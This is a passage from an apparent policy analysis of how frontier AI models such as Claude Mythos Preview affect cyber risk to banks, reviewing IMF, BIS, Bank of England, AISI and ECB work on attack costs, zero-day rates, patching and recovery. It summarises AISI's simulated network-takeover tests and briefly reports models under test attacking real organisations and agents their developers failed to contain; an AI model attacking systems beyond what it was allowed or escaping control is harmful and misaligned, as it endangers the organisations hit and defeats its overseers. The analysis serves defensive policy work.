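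As Banco de España noted, real attacks have caused parts of this without setting off a crisis. The IMF concluded in April 2024 that cyber incidents had not been systemic so far, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024).

A crisis requires every step to happen, so its probability is much lower than that of any single step. As an invented example, say attackers get hold of one serious flaw in widely shared software each year. If they have a one-in-ten chance of using it against several banks before the patches arrive, and one in ten of those attacks lasts long enough to cause a general shortage of cash, there will be one crisis a century on average. If AI triples the number of such flaws, the rate rises to three a century. If it also doubles the attackers' chance of beating the patches, the rate rises to six. The IMF's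 warning can therefore be right even though a systemic attack remains unlikely in any given year.

### What an attack costs

In *A Mythos moment?* (BIS Bulletin 129), Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the cost of the first step in this chain. The bulletin presents the views of four economists, not those of the BIS or its member central banks.

The measures of capability come from AISI, which uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, AISI plants a flaw in a system, and the model must find and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level tasks, Mythos succeeded 68.6% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%. If AISI divided the 95 tasks evenly, the expert level has about 24, and the gap between the two models is less than one task, which is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is the better attacker.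 It matters more that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos.

The other test is the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5 also took over the whole network in some of its attempts.

Aldasoro and colleagues used that token budget as the size of a full attack and multiplied it by what the models cost to run.

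| Model | Estimated cost of one simulated attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5 | About a fifth as much, or roughly $1,000–$2,000 |
| Cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek | As little as $50–$100 |

The cost for Mythos is a range because tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads, and the mix can vary. The BIS economists call such costs "not prohibitive" and expect less sophisticated attackers to join in as prices fall.

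But these figures are the cost of each attempt, whether or not it works. At Mythos Preview's success rate, each success would cost about $17,000 to $33,000, which is still very little for a state or an organised gang. A DeepSeek attempt costs about a hundredth as much as a Mythos attempt, so DeepSeek would match Mythos on cost per success if it completed the simulation in 3 of every 1,000 attempts. If it can't complete the simulation at all, its low price is irrelevant. The $50–$100 figure is the least informative in the table because the bulletin gives no success rate for the cheaper models.

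The estimates also cover only the model. A real attacker may need skilled people, and a thief needs a way to launder the money. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but in July Anthropic was still choosing who could use Mythos, so most criminals could not have bought access to it.

Such test scores go out of date quickly. Adrian and colleagues note that Mythos scored 100% on Cybench, a standard set of hacking problems, so Cybench can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. They worry that supervisors who rely on these scores, or on developers' own certificates, will underestimate what new models can do.

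### The 70% figure

The IMF published its October report on 13 October, during its annual meetings in Bangkok. According to the report, as covered in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it in over 70% of cases so far in 2026. That was 20 percentage points more than a year earlier. Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment correction, debt and cyberattacks could destabilise markets* (2026) adds that the share had more than doubled since 2021, when software makers typically had close to 300 days to fix a flaw.

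The June note contains a series from the tracking website Zero Day Clock, probably the same one. Adrian and colleagues define its "zero-day rate" as the percentage of exploited flaws whose first confirmed attack came on or before the day of public disclosure. This is slightly looser than the usual meaning of "zero-day", because a software maker may publish the patch on the same day as the flaw.

The IMF's percentage covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and these are rare. Google's security researchers found attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 23 in every 10,000, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). If the IMF's percentage applied to Google's data, attackers would have exploited about 16 of those 23 by the day of disclosure. The series doesn't cover how many computers the attackers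 reached, how much damage they did, or whether any victims were banks.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's own counts, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), don't support the increase. The table uses the totals and monthly averages that Help Net Security reported from this study. The last three rows are calculated from those figures.

| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
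|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Average zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Zero-days over the period | About 96 | About 88 |
| Other exploited flaws | About 31 | About 53 |
| Zero-days as a share of the total | About 76% | About 62% |

Both kinds of attack became more frequent in Google's data, but attacks on flaws that were already public grew faster, from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, so the zero-day share fell. The IMF's figure, by contrast, rose by 20 points. The two sources may differ in which attacks they know about and how they date them. Google's monthly counts are also small, and its researchers cautioned that a single hacking campaign, or the timing of a company's disclosures, can shift them, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

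The IMF's series may also exaggerate the recent rise if Zero Day Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure. Suppose attackers eventually exploit ten of the flaws disclosed each year: four by the day of disclosure, three within a few months and three after more than a year. The true share exploited by the day of disclosure is 40%, but a year after disclosure only seven of the ten have been exploited, so the share appears to be 57%. The latest year would therefore look worse than it should. This could explain some of the last jump, but not the whole increase since 2021.

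These figures don't show how much of the change is due to AI, because the series records when an attack happened but not how the attacker found the flaw. The rate was already about 50% a year earlier, well before Anthropic announced Mythos, so models of that class can't have caused the earlier rise. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The true share may be higher, because attackers don't announce which tools they use.

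AI could even lower the zero-day share. Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to study patches and published flaws and turn them into attacks more quickly. Because these attacks come after disclosure, they lower the zero-day share while increasing the risk to banks that patch slowly. ITPro reports that Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam saw two explanations for the small rise in zero-days. Either models are not yet good at finding important new flaws, or attackers are finding them and keeping quiet. He thought the latter less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws.

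### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The main argument against the IMF's chain is that a bank can use the same model as a criminal, but earlier and on source code the criminal has never seen. There is evidence for this. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. By Google's count, software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. In July, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck said AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

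That 1% is low, but it is about four times Google's figure of 0.23% for all flaws. The companies count differently, but the comparison suggests that attackers are more interested in the flaws AI finds. Google gives a plausible reason. Half of the flaws it attributes to AI let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of the others. In one case, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Customers who patched at once were protected, but the rest were exposed to attack. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

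In reply to the optimists, the IMF points to the delay in patching. A machine can find a flaw and write an attack very quickly, but a bank has to test a patch and install it on systems that customers are using. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the number of critical flaws published each day rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026, though they caution that growth in the software industry and in the number of security researchers also affects this count. If an organisation takes 30 days to patch each flaw, a rise from 10 a day to 20 increases the number open at any time from 300 to 600. A single bank uses only some of the software concerned, but its number of open flaws would also double unless it patched twice as fast.

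The BIS economists argue that defenders must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 100 possible ways in and closes each with 99% reliability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open is still about 63%. To get that below 10%, the bank has to raise its reliability to 99.9%, which means making a tenth as many mistakes. A tool that helps both sides equally to find flaws can therefore still favour the attacker.

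Defenders may also spend too little. If a bank finds a flaw in software that a hundred other banks use, it bears the whole cost of the search but gets only a small part of the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore argue for coordinating searches and sharing results, which would spread the cost. They conclude that costs "may favour attackers", but that the outcome depends on who has access to the best models, on computing power and on incentives. They leave open whether the surge of fixes will last or will fade because fewer bugs remain, which would be good news for defenders.

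The BIS argument is stronger about break-ins than about financial crises. An intruder needs only one way in to steal a customer list. Stopping payments for days requires moving through the bank's network undetected, which shifts the odds toward the defender because one alarm can be enough to catch the intruder. Evidence to October 2026 suggests that AI has increased the discovery of flaws far more than successful attacks, but attacks have increased too. Google counted about 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. This evidence supports the IMF's concern about unpatched banks more than it supports fears of an imminent systemic attack.

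### What the IMF wants governments to do

The IMF assumes that some attacks will succeed, so in May it urged authorities to limit how far an incident spreads and ensure that banks can recover quickly. In practice, this means dividing a bank's network into sections so that an intruder in the email system can't reach the payment system. The IMF admits that such controls are expensive and complicated, but considers them among the most effective. They also work whether or not the attacker used AI, so the advice is still sound even if the IMF has overestimated the technology.

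**Stress tests** are the part of the advice closest to what central banks already do. Many authorities rehearse cyberattacks and, separately, test whether banks have enough capital and cash to survive a recession. Adrian and colleagues want to combine the two. Such a test might begin with a cloud company going down for several days, then estimate which banks couldn't make payments, how short of cash that would leave other banks, what they would have to sell, and how those sales would affect prices. These estimates would add figures to the weakest part of the IMF's causal chain, which it now supports mostly by reasoning.

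Information sharing is harder. The June note asks for prompt reports of serious incidents, in a common format, that identify the services and suppliers involved. If three banks in three countries report trouble with the same program on the same morning, someone needs to see all three reports. But a bank may not want its supervisor to know about its flaws, as the dispute over Gold Eagle showed, and governments may not want to share intelligence with rivals. Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge the geopolitical limits and suggest stronger legal protections for those who share. They also suggest that operators of the most important financial infrastructure help test new AI models before release.

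Tobias Adrian, the June note's lead author, returned to shared suppliers in a post of 23 July, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026). He recommends that authorities map which AI and cloud companies the financial system depends on, set minimum standards for the important ones and plan for outages that hit many banks at once. He also recommends exercises that include AI-enabled attacks, and more investment in defensive AI.

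Adrian also warns that the rush to give banks the best models will create another shared dependency if officials approve only a few AI suppliers or nudge every bank towards the same ones. Banks that rely on the same developer's model to find their flaws will all miss whatever that model misses. Releasing a model only to selected partners has this drawback, although in the short run it is better than leaving banks without such a tool.

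Poorer countries use the same operating systems and cloud services as rich ones, but have fewer people to patch and supervise them. The June note adds that banks in these countries often buy custom software from small local vendors that take longer to produce patches. Obscurity gives this software some protection for now, but once attackers' models can analyze it, its flaws will stay open for longer. Adrian and colleagues therefore suggest using scarce computing power on these programs first. At the Bangkok meetings, Caio Ferreira of the IMF said that many emerging markets had not put enough resources into preventing attacks, according to Axadle's *IMF warns of elevated AI market correction risk and cyber threats*.

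Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, has used stronger language than her economists have in their published work. In April she said that the global financial system was not ready for AI-powered cyber threats, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). Later, while presenting the IMF's annual review of the eurozone economy in Brussels, she said that Mythos was "just the beginning". In the wrong hands, she added, such abilities "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Her economists describe disruption that could become systemic, and most of their advice assumes that good preparation can contain it.

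Georgieva said rich countries had to find a way to help poorer ones defend themselves, because attackers will use any big weakness in a connected system. She noted that no world cybersecurity organisation exists and said one was hard to imagine in the current political climate. The IMF can fill part of the gap by training supervisors and by examining cyber defences in its regular reviews of countries' financial systems.

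She also told governments to leave room in their budgets, since "patching costs money". Finance ministries are better placed to act on this than on most of the IMF's advice, because they control the money for public systems such as tax offices and state payment agencies. But spending on patching will compete with other demands, and in October the IMF was also telling governments to get their debts under control.

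## The Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the AI Security Institute

The IMF and BIS economists took much of their independent evidence on frontier models from AISI. AISI and the UK's financial authorities are part of the same state, so a central banker can ask the people who ran a test to explain its result. AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no authority over banks, and the Bank of England has none over AI developers. Judging whether a model could stop payments at a British bank requires both AISI's ability to observe what the model does to a simulated network and the Bank's supervisors' knowledge of how real banks' networks are built.

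### How information passes between them

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial markets and how firms treat their customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, also supervises banks and insurers. The Treasury is the lead department for the financial sector's resilience, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government's technical authority on cyberattacks.

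The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury are formally linked through the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which Parliament set up to find and reduce systemic risks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) lists the FCA's chief executive as a member, and a Treasury official attends without a vote. The Chancellor, who runs the Treasury, also meets the Governor to discuss the committee's reports. These meetings are too slow for an emergency. According to *Meeting minutes* (2026), the two met on 26 February to discuss a report from the previous December.

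AISI and the NCSC have no seat on the FPC, and their links with the Bank are looser. *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), a reply of 9 July to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, gives the best description of these links. Bailey wrote that the NCSC gives the Bank threat intelligence, technical expertise and national coordination. He said only that the Bank was "fortunate in being able to draw on the guidance and expertise" AISI offers. He mentioned no agreement that requires AISI to warn the Bank about a dangerous model or lets a bank supervisor ask for a particular test.

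Much of the practical contact takes place through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank co-chairs with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. In May 2026 CMORG brought financial firms together with the authorities, the NCSC and AISI to discuss frontier models. It then ran a webinar on reducing the risks and, in June, issued guidance that the NCSC helped prepare.

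AISI's work has influenced the Bank. The Insider's Russian-language article *Глава Банка Англии призвал финансовые организации готовиться к ИИ-атакам* describes how the Bank's July report used AISI's simulated attacks. But AISI publishes many of its results for anyone to use, so the UK's advantage depends on what AISI's staff tell the Bank in private, which outsiders can't assess.

### The guidance of May 2026

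On 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury published joint guidance for regulated financial firms and for financial market infrastructures, the companies that run payment and settlement systems (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). The full text, on the FCA's website, covers five areas.

| Area | What firms should do |
|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Make sure the board and senior managers understand frontier AI risks; take the threat into account in spending decisions, including on old systems that suppliers no longer support; consider whether insurance is adequate |
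| Vulnerabilities | Rank and fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate, while limiting the risk that the fixes cause trouble |
| Outside suppliers | Know which external programs, code libraries and services are connected to the network, including open-source software; be ready to deal with large numbers of flaws that third parties find |
| Protection | Control who can reach which systems and data; consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep up with an AI-driven attack |
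| Response and recovery | Be able to restore services quickly; consider the cyber resilience practices that the Bank, PRA and FCA published in October 2025 |

The guidance sets no deadlines, and a footnote says the authorities don't intend it to introduce new expectations. *United Kingdom* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, nevertheless describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules.

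The UK's operational resilience rules require a firm to identify its important business services, such as letting customers make payments, and to decide how long each could be down before the harm became intolerable. The firm must be able to stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Bailey told the committee that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as "severe but plausible". In 2024 a bank might have argued that simultaneous attacks through several unknown flaws were too far-fetched to plan for. It would struggle to argue that now, so the same rule requires more preparation.

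The weakness of this approach is that nobody has said how quickly banks should patch. A bank that cut its average patching time from 30 days to 25 could claim to be following the guidance, although some attackers exploit new flaws within a week. Firmer requirements may come from a consultation on cyber risk that the Bank and PRA are preparing. UK Finance (2026) told its members in July to expect the consultation.

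The three authorities also described the danger more starkly in May than the Bank did later. They wrote in the guidance that models' cyber capabilities already exceed those of a skilled practitioner, at higher speed and lower cost. In July, Bailey added that the best models still seemed to have trouble working reliably and covertly in demanding real-world conditions, and could be expensive to use at scale, though he didn't expect these limits to last. His account fits the evidence better, but a bank would need to prepare in much the same way whichever is right.

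### What the Financial Policy Committee said

The FPC met on 27 March, eleven days before the US Treasury's meeting with the bank chiefs, and was concerned mainly with banks' own use of AI. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little evidence that banks and insurers were using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, partly because firms didn't trust such unpredictable systems with their core decisions. But it expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked the Bank and the FCA to look further at AI agents in payments and financial markets.

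The committee was more worried about attackers by its next policy meeting on AI. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) reports the committee's judgement that frontier AI could pose material risks to UK financial stability. Their severity would depend on how fast the models improved, how far they spread to people with bad intentions, and how quickly firms strengthened their defences. In the severe case, unpatched flaws would pile up at banks and their suppliers, making a systemic attack much more likely.

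The committee also thought that patching could itself become a systemic risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank installs 200 software updates a month and one in every 1,000 causes an outage. Updates would then cause 2.4 outages a year. If AI tripled the number of updates, that would rise to 7.2. If staff then had less time to test each update and the failure rate doubled, it would reach 14.4, or more than one a month, even without any attacks. Bailey cited Anthropic's claim that by 22 May it had used Mythos to identify 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software alone. People still have to check whether each one is genuine, which adds to the workload.

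The June record deals more with questions that AI researchers study than most central bank documents do. The committee noted early signs that developers were using frontier AI to help build the next generation of models, though it regarded fully autonomous self-improvement as unproven. If that kind of progress speeds up, a bank could still be adapting to one generation of models when the next arrives.

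The Bank said in its July report that it was unclear whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). In a Bank survey cited by The Insider, 82% of market participants already put cyberattacks among the top five risks to the UK financial system, and 26% ranked them first.

By the committee's September meeting, AI developers had disclosed several cases in which models being tested attacked real organisations, including Hugging Face. LBC reports in *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* that the committee said these incidents reinforced its call for firms to prepare. Bailey said separately that work to test and understand the technology had to speed up.

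In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the committee drew attention to more sophisticated agents and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and when many interact. In March, the committee had worried that a bank might deploy an agent carelessly, but by November it also had to consider agents that no bank had deployed and that their developers had failed to contain.

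None of this has yet produced new rules for AI. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human was unlikely to be able to approve everything an agent does. Cyprus Mail describes this as her first signal that AI might need its own rules.

### Banks' access to Mythos

The more immediate problem for British banks in April was that Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, the model they were supposed to defend themselves against. CMORG met to discuss the model on 22 April, two weeks after its announcement, and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This was an early assessment by the industry and authorities of their own work. Within a month, the authorities were telling firms to fix flaws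 faster and warning that those that had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed.

AISI's access to Mythos could not replace a bank's own access, because attacking a simulated network doesn't reveal the flaws in the bank's software.

In a July letter, Bailey wrote that the most powerful models were still restricted to trusted partners. He supported some restriction, given what the models could do in the wrong hands. But he also said the Bank wanted firms to use the latest models they could get, and that many already were. He didn't say which British banks had Mythos, or on what terms. Individual firms' use of AI tools is confidential between them and their supervisors, so the letter doesn't show whether smaller banks had been left out.

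The Bank faced the same question about its own computers, which run the UK's main payment system. Bailey said the Bank was talking directly to leading AI developers and learning from the new models' capabilities.

### Rebuilding a bank from bare machines

Breeden went further in Bangkok on 15 October. "It's not enough now to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through," she told the annual meeting of the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that the Bank was working with banks on how to recover from an attack that disabled their main systems. Her worst fear was waking up to find a major bank or a piece of core infrastructure paralysed.

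As Bailey pointed out, the UK approach to operational resilience already assumes that disruption will happen. But officials now think an attacker could disable more of a bank at once and leave it less time to react.

Work on recovery had been building since the summer. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech in Sintra on 29 June, Breeden said it was up to central banks to ensure that "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability". MLex (2026) reports that she also asked whether firms should face stronger recovery requirements. The following week, Bailey told Parliament that these might involve, for example, a "bare metal rebuild" in an isolated environment or a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum level of service.

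Most large banks keep a second data centre that copies the first one continuously. This works well after a fire. After a cyberattack it may be useless, because the second centre can copy the attacker's changes along with everything else. A bare-metal rebuild starts instead with machines that have nothing installed on them, not even an operating system. In outline, the bank would have to:

1. Disconnect the infected network and find out how the attacker got in.
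2. Set up clean machines in a separate environment that the old network can't reach.
3. Install operating systems and banking software from copies that the attacker couldn't have altered.
4. Create new passwords and access rights for staff and programs, since the attacker may have stolen the old ones.
5. Load customers' balances from a protected backup, then add the payments made since that backup.
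6. Check the totals with other banks and the payment system, and reconnect.

In the third step, the trusted copy of a program may have the same flaw that let the attacker in, so the bank has to patch it before reconnecting. If the flaw is a zero-day, no patch exists, and the bank must find another way to block the attack.

The fifth step is difficult if the intruder has been inside for weeks, because recent backups may contain falsified records. If a bank processes 5 million payments a day and its last trusted backup is three weeks old, it must check and restore 105 million payments.

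All this takes time, and payment systems close at a fixed hour. Suppose a bank discovers an attack at 10 am and the payment system closes at 6 pm. The bank needs 4 hours to isolate the network, 14 to rebuild the machines and access rights, 6 to load the data and 4 to check the totals. It is ready after 28 hours, at 2 pm the next day, which is 20 hours past the deadline. These times are invented, and a large bank would probably take longer. Meanwhile, the banks expecting its payments are short of cash, and an emergency loan to the attacked bank would not help them.

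A stand-in facility, a small, separate system that can make only the most urgent payments, is meant to fill this gap. If the bank in the example could start one within three hours, it would be sending those payments by 1 pm and could rebuild the rest overnight. Cyprus Mail describes bare-metal systems as independent systems that take over when the main ones fail, which is closer to this option than to a rebuild. The facility would need a recent, trustworthy record of who has how much money. It would also need different software from the main system, or the same flaw could disable both.

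Such facilities are expensive, and much of the benefit goes to other banks, which get paid on time. Banks are therefore likely to spend too little on them, just as they are on searching for flaws in shared software. In June the FPC asked whether shared infrastructure might be needed. Sharing would lower the cost, but a stand-in system for ten banks would be another system that could fail for all ten at once.

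Breeden said the Bank needed to think about recovery "end-to-end across the financial system". A bank that has rebuilt its systems still can't make payments if other banks fear infection and refuse to reconnect. If several banks are attacked together, they may all need the same specialists on the same day. By October, supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine bare-metal plans, but the Bank had announced no general requirement to have such a plan and no target for how quickly it should work.

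### Which suppliers the regulators can now oversee

A bank that runs its systems on a cloud company's machines can't rebuild them while that company is down. HM Treasury (2024) says the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that banks' growing reliance on a few such suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight of them. Parliament created the regime for critical third parties in 2023. In October 2025, before the Treasury had designated any suppliers, a major cloud outage hit numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

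The first critical third party designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, each through a European or British subsidiary. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. The Treasury makes each designation after consulting the regulators and the company concerned, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) explains. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) describes the four as the start of a rolling programme.

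Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to the regulators, according to Verdict. Regulators can also demand information and enforce rules written for these suppliers. Until July, regulators mostly had to work through the banks, and even a large bank has limited power to make Amazon or Microsoft change how it runs a data centre. Banks are still responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

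The Treasury could designate an AI developer if so many banks came to depend on its model that an outage would threaten financial stability. Regulators could then ask how the developer would keep its service running and what banks should do if the service stopped. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) confirms that the law sets no limit on the number of designations.

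The regulators could not use designation to control what the developer releases, because their oversight covers only the systemic services that a company provides to the financial sector. Like the EU's rules on suppliers, the regime doesn't cover a model that no bank has bought. Designation would therefore address the danger that banks relying on the same model could all lose it at once, but not the attacks that have worried officials since April.

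Smaller suppliers are another gap. Bailey warned that some technology companies provide important services to several industries but fall below the threshold for designation. Attackers might well prefer to target these companies because they probably have fewer security staff than Microsoft.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, had been pressing for designations before Mythos. In a January report on AI in financial services, it recommended that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). By April, the Treasury still hadn't committed to bringing the major companies into the regime before the end of the year.

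The committee was less critical of the Bank, which had told members it was testing AI risks to the financial system. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes the committee's view that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", alongside its complaint of "apparent inertia" over designation. But the testing Breeden described concerned herding, the correlated trading that the FSB had warned about in 2024, and a bank could pass such a test while remaining highly vulnerable to an attack.

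Dame Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, wrote to Bailey on 25 June to ask about frontier AI and cybersecurity, including which part of the system led on financial services. Bailey answered that cyber resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and the national security authorities, and added in a footnote that the Treasury is the lead department for the sector. He also said he expected the first designations within days, and the Treasury announced them the day after his letter.

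The Treasury designated cloud companies but no AI developer, which was half of what the committee had recommended in January. That is a defensible place to start, because banks already depend heavily on the cloud, whereas in March the FPC had found little sign that they relied on advanced AI for core decisions.

Bailey's answer about who leads is less satisfactory. Sharing the work makes sense when the expertise is spread over many bodies, and in normal times they can settle differences in a meeting. But if an attack hit several banks in one morning, someone would have to decide within minutes whether to disconnect them from the payment system, and his letter doesn't say who.

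He did tell the committee that the Bank's testing plans had changed. Its system-wide cyber stress tests, which rehearse an attack on the whole sector, would probably give more weight to simultaneous disruption at many firms and to failures that spread through shared suppliers. In *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Martin (2026) reports that Bailey, as chair of the FSB, urged financial firms and technology companies around the world to prepare for the same scenarios.

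## The European Central Bank and Asian authorities: supervising banks against models built abroad

The Bank of England could ask AISI, which is also part of the British state, what Claude Mythos Preview had done in tests. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks, was less able to learn about the model. In the spring, Anthropic was refusing to give European banks and regulators access to it. The ECB had no power to change that, but it could require the banks it supervised to prepare, and in July it gave them until 31 October 2026 to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks.

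### From a meeting to a deadline

The ECB began by calling banks to a meeting on 26 May. It seldom holds unscheduled meetings on a single subject, according to *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said the ECB had been raising the same weaknesses with banks for years. A slower pace may have been good enough before, he said, but banks now had to fix the weaknesses faster.

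Elderson was particularly worried about the period after a software company publishes a patch, when an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw the patch repairs. He thought this might now take 30 minutes instead of weeks.

Suppose one bank installs patches 20 days after release and another after 5. If attackers need a week to work out the flaw, the slower bank is exposed for 13 days and the faster one not at all. If they need 30 minutes, the slower bank is exposed for almost 20 days and the faster one for almost 5. The faster bank loses its safety margin even though it patches as quickly as before.

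Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, then set the deadline in a letter dated 7 July. The letter went to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) describes the new models as a long-term change that makes existing risks faster and larger. Buch asked each bank to assess the effect on its own systems and write an action plan with concrete measures, resources, assigned responsibilities and dates.

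In the short term, banks should find and protect everything outsiders can reach through the internet, including open-source code and software from suppliers. They should prepare to install more patches more often, and write this faster pace into their contracts with technology suppliers. They should also watch their networks more closely for intruders, using AI tools where appropriate.

The longer-term part covers replacing obsolete systems, dividing networks into sections and practising recovery from fast attacks that use zero-day vulnerabilities. Buch advised banks to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England later gave the same advice in Bangkok.

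Buch also suggested that banks consider whether their rules for granting loans still reflect the risk. Banco de España had said in the spring that severe and frequent cyberattacks could weaken companies, some of which might then fail to repay their bank loans. A bank could therefore lose money even if its own defences were excellent.

Other central banks were less demanding. On the day Buch sent her letter, Andrew Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said the Bank of England's approach was "not about issuing edicts", according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, a Reuters report. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve that day supported lighter supervision for lower-risk uses of AI. She was discussing banks' adoption of AI, so her remarks do not show that the Fed would be equally relaxed about attackers.

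### The legal basis

Buch based the request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks' own systems as well as their suppliers, and requires banks to test those systems and keep critical services running. She did not cite a particular article. In practice, the ECB was asking banks to show how they would meet existing duties now that attackers were faster.

Each bank's management is responsible for responding. German banking law also makes management responsible, according to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The firm also expected Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, and its counterparts elsewhere to make similar demands of the smaller banks that national authorities supervise.

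InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reported in July, without giving a source, that the ECB had planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply. Banks have other reasons to cooperate, because they submit their plans to the joint supervisory teams that examine them all year round and will monitor their progress. Buch also told banks to promptly deal with security weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including those from a 2024 cyber stress test.

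DORA also helps with shared suppliers, because it requires financial firms to keep registers of the technology companies they use. If half the banks in a country list the same small software firm, supervisors can see the common dependency before it causes problems. But some firms are exempt, and the registers may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, as the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) pointed out in July in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). For example, a bank may list its cloud company without knowing which open-source programs that company relies on.

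### What the banks wanted in return

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, had written to the ECB on the day of the May meeting. AFME's *Frontier AI* (2026) argued that inspections and questionnaires took up the time of the specialists needed to fix flaws. Buch's letter met some of AFME's requests.

| AFME's request in May | The ECB's position in July |
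|---|---|
| Cancel the 2026 IT risk questionnaire | Postponed from September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Delay on-site inspections | Possible changes, case by case |
| Delay the penetration tests that DORA requires | No specific commitment |
| Accept more downtime while banks install patches | Banks should patch quickly "while maintaining operational stability" |

The last of these is the hardest to settle because supervisors have spent years pressing banks to keep their services running, and a bank that takes a payment system offline to patch it interrupts the service on purpose. The ESRB describes cases in which attackers can work out a flaw from its patch before a bank can safely test and install the patch. The bank must then either take the system offline or leave it exposed for a time, and AFME wanted supervisors not to hold a short outage against the bank.

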